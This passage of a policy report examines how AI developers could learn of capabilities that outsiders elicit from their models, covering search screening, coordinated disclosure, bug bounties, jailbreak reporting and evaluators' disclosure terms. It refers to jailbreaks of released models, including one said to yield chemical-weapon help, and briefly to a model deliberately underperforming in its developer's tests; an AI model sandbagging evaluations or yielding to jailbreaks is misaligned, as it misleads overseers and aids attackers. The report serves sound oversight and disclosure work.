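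A person who knows the developer's tests should therefore make the final decision. That person confirms that the paper used the right model and a comparable task, then fills in the seven fields of the finding's record. Rejected papers need only a line with the reason, as in EMA's archive. The log should also give the date, exact query and number of results for each search, so that someone else can repeat the search.

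Machine screening takes little enough compute to run every day. A month's 2,200 abstracts come to roughly a million tokens, which is less than AISI normally allows for a single attempt at one of its hacking tasks. A person can then read the flagged papers weekly, or immediately if one appears to cross a threshold.

### Checking a sample of the rejects

Nobody will notice a finding that the screen wrongly rejects unless someone reads some of the rejected papers. The human coders for *Frontier Lag* read only papers that a classifier had passed. Both accepted just 177 of 450, which shows that an early version of the classifier let in many unsuitable papers, but not whether it left out suitable ones. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this and plan to sample the rejects in a later version.

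Reading a random sample of rejected papers is a poor way to check for missed findings when findings are rare. In the worked example, the screen rejects about 343 papers a month, or 4,100 a year, and perhaps four of those 4,100 contain a finding. Someone who reads 50 rejects a month, or 600 a year, will probably see none of the four. If those 600 contain no findings, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.5% of all rejects do. There could still be about 20 missed findings a year, compared with about 39 that the screen caught.

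A more informative test is for the developer to collect 20 published findings, hide them among ordinary papers and count how many the screen flags. If it flags all 20, the developer can be 95% confident that its sensitivity for findings of that kind is at least 86%. The 20 should not include any that the team used to write the queries or prompts, because the screen would do well on those anyway. Published findings that the developer already knows about also tend to be famous and clearly written, so the screen may do worse on an obscure paper with a vague abstract.

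Both methods are worth using, because the random sample may reveal a kind of finding that nobody thought to include among the 20. The team can also have the language model rate each paper, then read the rejects that came closest to passing, where mistakes are most likely.

The test should cover the keywords as well as the screen. If the keywords find 60% of relevant papers and the screen flags 90% of those, the whole search finds only 54%. Improving the screen to 99% would raise that to 59%, while improving the keywords to 80% would raise it to 72%.

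### What searching cannot find

A search can't find a result before someone publishes it. Suppose a university group gets a higher score from a model than its developer did in March, and submits a paper to a journal in April. If publication takes 155 days, the median for coding, the paper appears in September, when the developer may have already replaced the model. Searching daily instead of monthly would find the paper about two weeks sooner. Posting a preprint in April would have let a search find the result five months sooner.

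Other papers are available but give too little detail about their methods. Only 1.2% of the full texts that *Frontier Lag* could assess disclosed every test setting that applied, and only 5.6% of those on models able to use tools reported whether the model had any. A query for "scaffold" will miss a paper that calls its scaffold "our pipeline" or doesn't mention it. Reporting is better in leading medical journals but still inadequate. In an audit of 159 papers from these journals by Ko and colleagues, cited in *Frontier Lag*, 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

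Paywalls and file formats add to the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve readable full text for only about a quarter of the admitted papers, and recent papers were under-represented in that quarter. Screening the rest has to rely on abstracts.

Their search also left out papers in languages other than English, which they plan to add later. EMA's approach is better because it has no language restriction and uses translation where needed. People who use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba are likely to discuss them in Chinese, often on sites that an English-language team doesn't visit. Language models can translate the results cheaply, but someone who knows the field should write the queries, because searching for a dictionary translation of "scaffold" or "harness" will return results about construction or horse riding.

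No search will uncover a result that its finder keeps secret. A criminal group won't tell the developer, but a company protecting its scaffold or a researcher who thinks publication would do harm might tell them if there were a safe way to do so and a reason to make the effort.

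## Running a programme through which outsiders report capabilities

Software companies have long encouraged outsiders to report security flaws to them before telling the public. In the usual process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and no one publishes the details until the company has fixed it. An AI developer could set up a similar programme to learn of findings that no search would uncover. It would have to change the step in which the company fixes the flaw, because a developer can seldom remove a capability from a model the way a programmer removes a flaw from software.

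### How software companies handle a reported flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of image file lets an attacker take over a photo viewer. Coordinated disclosure would usually go like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the company the file, the version of the viewer and the steps that reproduce the problem.
2. The company acknowledges the report, so the researcher knows that somebody has read it.
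3. Engineers reproduce the problem, confirm that it is a security flaw and judge how serious it is.
4. The engineers write and test a fix. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps the details private for an agreed period, called an embargo, which typically lasts a few months.
5. The company releases the fix, and both sides can then publish. The public notice often gives the flaw a CVE number (from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

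An embargo with an end date gives the company time to protect its users and a reason to act quickly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a policy for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, sets a target of disclosure within 7 days if attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic may extend this by another 7 days if the software's maintainer is working on a fix. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, unless it has credible evidence of attacks. If the maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

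Coordinators are most useful when a flaw affects several companies. The photo viewer's flaw might be in code that 40 other programs also use. The researcher may not know which programs those are, and if one company published its fix early, attackers could study it to learn how to attack the others. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how it has accepted reports since 1988, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Because CERT/CC also knows about the flaw, no single company can keep it secret indefinitely.

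### What changes when there is nothing to patch

The hypothetical university group raised a model's score on hacking exercises from 31% to 47% using the model as released. The developer could try to retrain the model to be worse at hacking, but that would take time and might make it less useful to customers who defend networks.

The developer can still respond in three ways. It can re-test the model with the new scaffold to learn how far the gain extends. It can tighten access, for example by checking who its customers are before letting them use the model for security work. It can warn the people who would have to defend against the capability, such as network operators or companies that make DNA to order. Only re-testing and warnings help once the weights are public.

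Tightening access can mean shutting it down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the US government to shut down access within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

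Quartz (2026) lists four criteria in the draft: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. SecurityBrief UK says a jailbreak rates as severe only when it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or saves them substantial expertise, time or resources on a harmful task. In one of Anthropic's examples, help with finding a particular software flaw would have been very valuable to an attacker before the flaw was public, but it gives no extra advantage now that ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

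This scale would also be useful for sorting capability findings, but it measures something different from the elicitation gap. An outsider might get a model to do far more than its developer reported, yet give attackers nothing new because a rival's model could already do it. The developer should still record the result, since its safety case may rely on a wrong number, but it has little reason to ask the finder to delay publication.

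When an embargo is justified, the two sides need to agree on an end date at the start. A software embargo can end when the fix is ready, but a model's capability may never be fixed, so a finder who promised to stay silent until then could wait forever. In their 2024 proposal, O'Brien and colleagues say defenders gain time when hostile people do not know about the capability, and when those who do know cannot get access to a model that has it. A developer that runs its own model can restrict access during the embargo. If the weights are public, defenders can rely only on secrecy, which lasts until someone else discovers the capability.

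Rivals may not take long to build a comparable scaffold. NVIDIA and *Tycho* apparently both reached perfect scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games within about a month of Claude Opus 5's release. If rivals could build a scaffold in a month, keeping quiet about it for a year would mostly keep defenders uninformed. In many cases, it would be better to publish the task and the score early and withhold the working scaffold until defenders have had time to prepare.

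### A government coordinator for capability reports

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI capabilities that could endanger the public. Finders would include developers, contracted evaluators, government testers and independent researchers. They would report to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, such as a government agency, an AI company or a firm that rents out computing power.

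Developers would have a legal duty to report. Independent researchers could report voluntarily to the developer, the coordinator or both, and employees who feared retaliation would have their own protected route. The proposal's estimated cost for the office is about $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That budget suits an office that examines a few serious claims closely. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from five to ten leading companies. They thought independent researchers could come to submit more numerous but less credible reports, some of which might still be important.

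One of their two worked scenarios shows how an outside finding would reach the coordinator. A company develops a new version of a protein-design tool that can be adapted to design viruses. Before release, academic biosecurity researchers use scaffolding and fine-tuning to get much more dangerous designs from it than expected. They tell the company, which must tell the coordinator if reporting is mandatory. If reporting is voluntary and the company keeps quiet, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves.

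The coordinator sends the report to a working group led by the defence or health department, and the group's leader has a government laboratory check whether the designs work. The agencies may then ask the company to restrict the tool to people who are affiliated with a recognised institution and have a good reason to use it. Over a longer period, DNA manufacturers develop new ways to screen orders, because the tool's designs do not resemble the known pathogens that current screening looks for. Government scientists may also use the tool to design vaccines.

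All the useful work in the scenario is checking the claim, restricting access and preparing defences; nobody repairs the tool. How well the restrictions work depends on timing. O'Brien and colleagues describe the tool in their summary as open-source, so if the researchers had made their discovery a month after release, anyone who wanted the tool could already have had a copy.

The scenario's compulsory route relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which required companies to give the US government certain test results for their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that the order was legally fragile, because it relied on a power that governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They wanted Congress to pass a stronger reporting law.

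The revocation removed a duty from companies but changed little for independent researchers. The order had never required them to report anything, and O'Brien and colleagues found no clear place in government for them to send a voluntary report. Gold Eagle, a newer US body, does not obviously fill this gap. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes it as a voluntary clearinghouse, announced in July 2026, in which software projects and critical infrastructure operators coordinate their scanning for vulnerabilities.

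The proposal advises developers to give outsiders an explicit way to report a capability, say roughly which capabilities are worth reporting, and publish their response times. Developers can do all of this without legislation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adding a box to the company's existing security form to mark that a report concerns a capability and not a jailbreak, so that staff can send it to the right team. A separate inbox might work less well, because one report can describe both a capability and a jailbreak.

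### A standard report and a shared centre

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel summarised a broader set of proposals from 34 researchers. The researchers wanted developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaw, including those unrelated to security. Their main proposals were a standard report, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central body to pass reports on.

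The standard report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also names the policy that the flaw violates and, for bad outputs, states how often they occur. All of this except the violated policy suits a capability finding and overlaps with the seven-field record described earlier. If a security firm gets a model to solve more hacking exercises, on the firm's own test network and with the developer's permission, neither the firm nor the model has violated a policy. The finder could instead name the published claim or threshold that the result contradicts.

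The central body, which Longpre and Appel call a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who could help: developers, companies that host models, app makers, government agencies and eventually the public. For sensitive reports, it would decide how long the embargo lasts and handle requests to extend it. A central body would suit reports about a scaffold that improves models from several companies. XBOW, for instance, would need to report its platform only once instead of contacting every company whose model it had tried.

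Many of the same researchers have since built a working form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems. Only 3 accepted anonymous reports, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the exact model, its version and how the finder accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

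FLARE-AI has six required fields and accepts flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is broad enough to include a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused. One report can go to several developers, coordinators and databases. However, when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

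CERT/CC plans to bring FLARE-AI reports into its own process, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. It could then issue CVE numbers and warn every affected company. That should work well for flaws in AI products, but a CVE number is an awkward label for a capability because there may be no faulty component to name and no repaired version to install. CERT/CC's list of contacts would still help get a warning to the right people.

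### What the companies' programmes accept

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI launched one for safety problems rather than conventional security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists three areas: AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's own confidential information, and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. It may consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

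A pure capability finding would probably not qualify. Suppose XBOW had discovered GPT-5's hacking ability under these rules and wanted to tell OpenAI before publishing. Nobody had hijacked an agent, leaked a secret or evaded an account ban. The case-by-case provision probably would not cover the finding either, because OpenAI could not take any discrete step to stop GPT-5 from working well in XBOW's scaffold. An employee who rejected the report would be applying the rules correctly. XBOW might have had more success through a personal contact at the company, but an unknown researcher would not have one.

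A minimum success rate also suits reports of flaws better than reports of capabilities. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time, which is a reasonable way to exclude flukes. The same rule would exclude some of the most important capability findings. If a model succeeds at a network attack in only 10% of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of at least one success. At $10 per attempt, the 20 attempts cost $200. A programme for capability findings should ask for the success rate and the number of attempts, without setting a minimum rate.

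The private campaigns are closer in subject, but they test safeguards rather than capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten fixed questions on biology and chemistry that its safeguards should have blocked. A biologist who got better answers from GPT-5 than OpenAI had seen, but on a different question, could not have entered them.

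Anthropic has several channels for outside reports. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous content. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic also began accepting reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The most promising channel for a capability finding is email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to write, in enough detail for the company to replicate what they found, about "safety issues, 'jailbreaks,' and similar concerns", which arguably include surprising capabilities.

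Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with a model's output from their vulnerability programmes. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a method. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models.

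| Programme | What outsiders can report | Would a pure capability finding fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's information, evasion of account controls | Probably not |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Jailbreaks in a chosen field, by accepted applicants | No, unless a jailbreak also reveals a new ability |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks of its classifiers, by accepted applicants | No, with the same exception |
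| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of one model | No, with the same exception |
| Anthropic, safety email address | Safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns | Arguably |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Security flaws, including some attacks through prompts | No |
| Meta, vulnerability programme | Conventional security flaws | No |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Problems with its models | Possibly |
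| FLARE-AI | Any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident in any AI system | Yes, as a hazard, but few organisations receive its reports |

Each of these companies could improve matters without a new bounty by adding "the model can do more than you reported" to an existing form and sending those reports to the people who run its capability tests. The form should also say that the company wants such reports even if the finder broke no rule and can't suggest a fix.

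### Why finders report or stay silent

Most of the known finders wanted to publish. Academic researchers need papers, XBOW and Poetiq had products to promote, and a leaderboard entry has little value if nobody can see it. A private programme will therefore lose many finders if it bars them from ever publishing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the existing jailbreak bounties demand confidentiality. Anthropic's model safety programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI states in its terms that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). These terms may also prevent participants from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Someone who refuses the terms can publish the finding on social media or tell no one.

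They suggest a narrower agreement. Participants would keep dangerous outputs and full prompts private, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Participants could also inform governments and other affected companies at any time. For capability findings, only the set period makes sense, because there may never be a fix. The EU code of practice already limits how long its signatories may delay publication by certain outside evaluators.

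Anthropic's Fable 5 programme shows that a company can accept looser terms. The programme does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other companies. They attribute this openness to pressure from the US government rather than to any special feature of hacking. If they are right, other programmes could adopt the same terms without much difficulty.

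Some finders stay silent because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. Terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter honest research. They propose a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its testing rules.

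A company that promises not to sue researchers for testing its models' capabilities should also promise not to close their accounts. Someone who runs 200 hacking exercises through a model looks much like a criminal to an automated monitoring system. If the company closes the account, the researcher cannot repeat the result or answer questions about it. The company could let researchers register an account before they begin testing, but it should still accept reports from people who did not register, because many findings are accidental and some finders will want to remain anonymous.

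A company cannot promise researchers protection from legal action by others. It cannot authorise a researcher to attack a hospital's network, whatever its own terms permit. O'Brien and colleagues point to harder cases in US law. If a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who received them might be committing a crime, although nobody has tested how the law applies to AI. Checking a result can also be illegal, for example if it means making a controlled drug. In such cases, researchers should be able to report what they suspect without proving it.

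Security researchers can earn large sums for reporting conventional flaws. OpenAI, for example, offers a base payment of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). No comparable price exists for a capability finding, and setting one is difficult. A flat fee would encourage people to split one large gain into several small reports, while a fee that kept rising with the score would reward them for building better attack tools.

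A developer could avoid both problems by paying for the share of its safety margin that a finding newly uses up:

payment = R × (S_found − S_known) / (T − S_dev)

Here R is the payment for using up the whole margin, S_found is the finder's score, S_known is the best score the developer already knew about, T is the threshold and S_dev is the developer's original score. Any score above T counts as T. Suppose R is $10,000 and, on the hacking exercises, the developer's original score is 31% and the threshold is 40%. The university group would earn the full $10,000 for its score of 47%. If somebody had already reported 37%, the group would get (40 − 37)/(40 − 31) of it, or about $3,300. The group would earn nothing extra by splitting the result into several reports or by raising its score from 47% to 60%.

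The formula would also reward people for reporting quickly, before someone else narrowed the remaining margin. The developer would have to publish its scores and thresholds, and confirm each result before paying so that it doesn't reward lucky runs. Payment would probably attract independent researchers more than companies. A firm whose scaffold is its main product will not hand it over for $10,000, but it might agree to run the scaffold on the developer's tests in return for early access to the next model.

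Finders also need to believe that somebody will read what they send. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects, and included evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. By August 2026, he had received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so he has contacts that most people lack. Even he found that companies disputed the severity of his reports, set their own timetables and did not guarantee any action.

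Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because a record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it caused SpaceXAI's silence, and an understaffed team would produce the same result. Their evidence is mostly personal experience and concerns jailbreaks. Companies may be less likely to respond to capability findings, since the person who reads the report has no obvious fix to request from engineers. But a finding that a model is better than its developer thought is less embarrassing, at least when the capability is harmless.

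Disputes over severity are harder to settle. Companies judge jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders usually cannot see, and they have an interest in low ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics, allow appeals to an independent expert and report how often they overrule that expert. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to rate jailbreaks, with bounties funded by the developers. Practice in the software industry only partly supports this. When Anthropic finds a software flaw, it generally lets the maintainer decide how serious the flaw is. But it also allows itself to proceed if the maintainer does not answer, and a finder who writes to an AI developer should be able to do the same. The developer's policy could, for example, expressly permit the finder to approach a coordinator or a safety institute after 15 days without a reply.

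### When too many reports arrive

A programme that is easy to use can attract more reports than its staff can read. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has run a bug bounty for more than a decade. Its *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security problem. Some described attacks that would not work, and others covered matters GitHub had already ruled out. Several programmes elsewhere had shut down.

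GitHub first tightened its standards for evidence. A report now needs a working demonstration of the attack, and a person must check the output of any automated tool before submitting it. GitHub lets researchers use AI but asks them to leave out the long background that AI systems tend to add.

This was not enough, and in July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced a larger restructuring. It created a permanent invitation-only tier with faster responses and higher payments, and set lower payments for everyone else:

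| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub also limited submissions from people without a good record on HackerOne, to reduce the number of "low-effort and AI-generated reports". Newcomers can submit up to four reports while they establish a record. GitHub has not published figures showing how much of the increase came from AI-written reports, and it says that the number of genuine reports has grown too.

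Other organisations are under similar strain. At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026), which runs the shared catalogue of flaws, heard that AI was adding work at every stage, from sorting reports to repairing software. One response is to share the sorting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* describes a new coordinator, built on the platform that CERT/CC uses, for AI-assisted reports to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. OpenAI has raised its security bounties and, like GitHub, rewards good evidence, paying a bonus for high-quality reports.

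Capability reports are especially exposed to this problem because they are easy to invent and expensive to check. A language model can write a convincing account of a new scaffold, including a table of scores, in a minute. If 200 reports arrived in a month, re-testing them all on the hacking exercises at about $2,000 each would cost the developer $400,000. If a person first spent ten minutes checking the evidence in each report and rejected 90% of them, the reading would take 33 hours and testing the rest would cost $40,000.

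A complete log of the model's attempts, including the failures, is the equivalent of GitHub's working demonstration. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also look up the account's activity, with the finder's permission, to confirm that the claimed runs took place. This check doesn't require the finder's code, which helps a company that wants to keep its scaffold secret. The developer can't check account activity for a model that the finder ran on a private computer, so the log matters more there.

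GitHub's reliance on track records would work less well for capability reports. Security researchers may report dozens of flaws a year, but someone like Land, who spent months on one system for solving grid puzzles, may have only one result to report. An invitation-only tier for people with several earlier findings would exclude him. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known evaluators and experts an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. A developer could do that and still let each newcomer submit a few reports, provided each report included a log.

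## Reporting duties for evaluators

Independent researchers who use a reporting programme have usually promised the developer nothing, but an evaluator's agreement with a developer may give it access to unreleased models and restrict what it can say about them. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 31% of a set of hacking exercises, and an evaluator gets the model to solve 47%. The evaluator could tell the developer, the developer's board, a safety institute, other companies with similar models, or the public. Whether it must tell any of them depends on its contract, any professional standard it follows, and the law.

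The urgency of a report also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, the developer can still postpone the launch or add safeguards, and few people outside the company can use the model. After release, customers may already be able to do what the evaluator did, so a delay in reporting leaves defenders unprepared.

### What a contract allows

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends an agreement for evaluators who work inside a developer, covering access, the handling of information, independence, and legal protection. The confidentiality clause matters most for reporting. It might protect only particular secrets, such as the model's design, or it might forbid the evaluator to reveal anything without the developer's consent. Under the broader clause, an evaluator who found that the model had crossed a threshold could tell only the developer. The paper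 also warns against giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records. An evaluator that had to hand over its logs at the end of a contract would struggle to prove its finding later.

Some arrangements explicitly let the evaluator's client decide whether to report the results. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could have Scale test their models with methods it was developing jointly with the US AI Safety Institute, then choose whether to share the results with the institute. A developer could therefore share only the reassuring results.

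The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wants developers to give up some control over what evaluators report. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for narrower non-disclosure agreements and for prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and a company's board or "other privileged oversight bodies". Developers could redact published findings only temporarily, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, customers' data, security and public safety. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and would keep their funding after an unflattering result.

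The letter does not say whether a safety institute counts as an oversight body, so a contract should. An evaluator that wants to be able to report capability findings should ask for:

- a list of who may receive a finding, including at least one safety institute
- a date after which it may publish without the developer's consent
- permission to keep its logs
- an exemption from confidentiality for any result that it can reproduce through public access

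The exemption matters after release. An evaluator may build a scaffold and get a result with it while testing an early version of a model, then get the same result from the public version. Without the exemption, the developer could argue that the result came from confidential work.

Evaluators can also tell readers whether a developer has removed anything important from a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. If METR includes such a statement in every report, a safety institute that sees a report without one will know to ask why.

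### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. The evaluator should at least be able to send the model any query, and ideally have access to its internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over its methods and how it presents its results. These conditions affect what an evaluator can find as well as what it can publish. An evaluator limited to 1 million tokens per task would have missed the gains on software tasks that AISI saw at 10 million.

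Under Requirement 5.4, an evaluator must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities that it discovers during its independent evaluations. This may not cover capability findings, because a model that is unexpectedly good at something may not have a vulnerability. The standard is voluntary, although the AI Evaluator Forum counts Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters.

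Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's checks on conflicts of interest have large gaps. The checklist asks whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No". (Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures for this, so METR had not hidden the talks.)

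Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even when nobody censors them. An evaluator measuring capabilities can give in to this pressure without hiding anything, by no longer improving its scaffold once its score matches the developer's. A duty to report would not reveal the higher score that further work might have produced.

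### Transluce's policy and a capability with no fix

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote its policy to satisfy requirement 5.4. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
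- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would help them meaningfully.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually waits no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. If other AI systems may have the same vulnerability, Transluce may tell their developers too.

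Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The 47% score on the hacking exercises does not fit well into either category. It isn't a security vulnerability under the policy, because no specific fix exists. People might not agree that it is undesirable, since companies that defend networks want a model that can find weaknesses. It could be a behavioural flaw if the model had deliberately underperformed in the developer's tests, because that category includes behaviour that undermines evaluation results. But it would not be one if the developer had merely used a weak scaffold.

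If Transluce treated the score as a behavioural flaw anyway, the lack of a feasible fix would count against warning the developer early. That makes sense for a model that flatters its users, because people can switch products as soon as they hear about the problem. It makes less sense for a dangerous capability, because an early warning gives the developer time to restrict access and warn defenders.

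The policy's exception for dangerous information would probably produce a better result. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when the weights are public or nobody can patch the system. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public. Staff could therefore publish the score and send the scaffold privately to the developer, but the policy does not require them to. The policy also does not list governments among those Transluce will notify.

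Another exception covers binding agreements. If a non-disclosure agreement conflicts with the policy, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Transluce is candid about this limit, which is probably unavoidable for an organisation that needs access. But a developer's contract can therefore override the policy for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test themselves.

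Evaluators could solve the classification problem by adding a category for capability findings. It might cover any result that uses up at least a quarter of the developer's stated safety margin, whether or not a fix exists. The evaluator would report these results to the developer within five working days and set a publication date that does not depend on a fix.

### How SecureBio and Apollo Research differ

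SecureBio tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says that developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, which can reveal abilities that the released version's refusals hide.

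SecureBio withholds hazardous information. To decide what is hazardous, it checks a reference set of dangerous biology requests, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. Although it may consult governments, it does not promise to send them its findings, and it sets no deadline for publication.

Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the organisation's highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify any wider release. This reduces the risk of publishing something dangerous by mistake, but it may also delay a useful warning.

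| Evaluator | Who hears first | Deadline for publication | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | The developer, for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behavioural flaws | Usually 60 days for security vulnerabilities; none for behavioural flaws | None stated |
| SecureBio | The developer | None stated | May advise on which information is hazardous |
| Apollo Research | Not stated | None stated | Apollo "engages closely" with them in general |

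Canadian government guidance offers a way to fill the last column. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. It suggests that evaluators could securely send the developer or a government institute results that describe jailbreak methods. Evaluators could do the same with the scaffold behind a dangerous capability finding. Evaluators do not have to follow this guidance.

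### The terms in the EU code

Only developers sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, so it cannot oblige evaluators to report anything, but it does protect those who choose to publish. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed are exempt.

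A signatory may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train its models on the test material without the evaluators' permission. It also may not retaliate by legal or technical means, for example by suing evaluators or closing their accounts. This protection applies only if evaluators follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and do not deliberately disrupt the model, unlawfully access confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone.

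Under that procedure, the developer may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases. If it learned of a finding on Monday 1 June 2026, the limit would expire on 13 July, ignoring public holidays. Transluce's own limit on how long it will wait, 60 days, would run until 31 July. The two limits are compatible because Transluce can choose to wait longer than the code lets a developer require.

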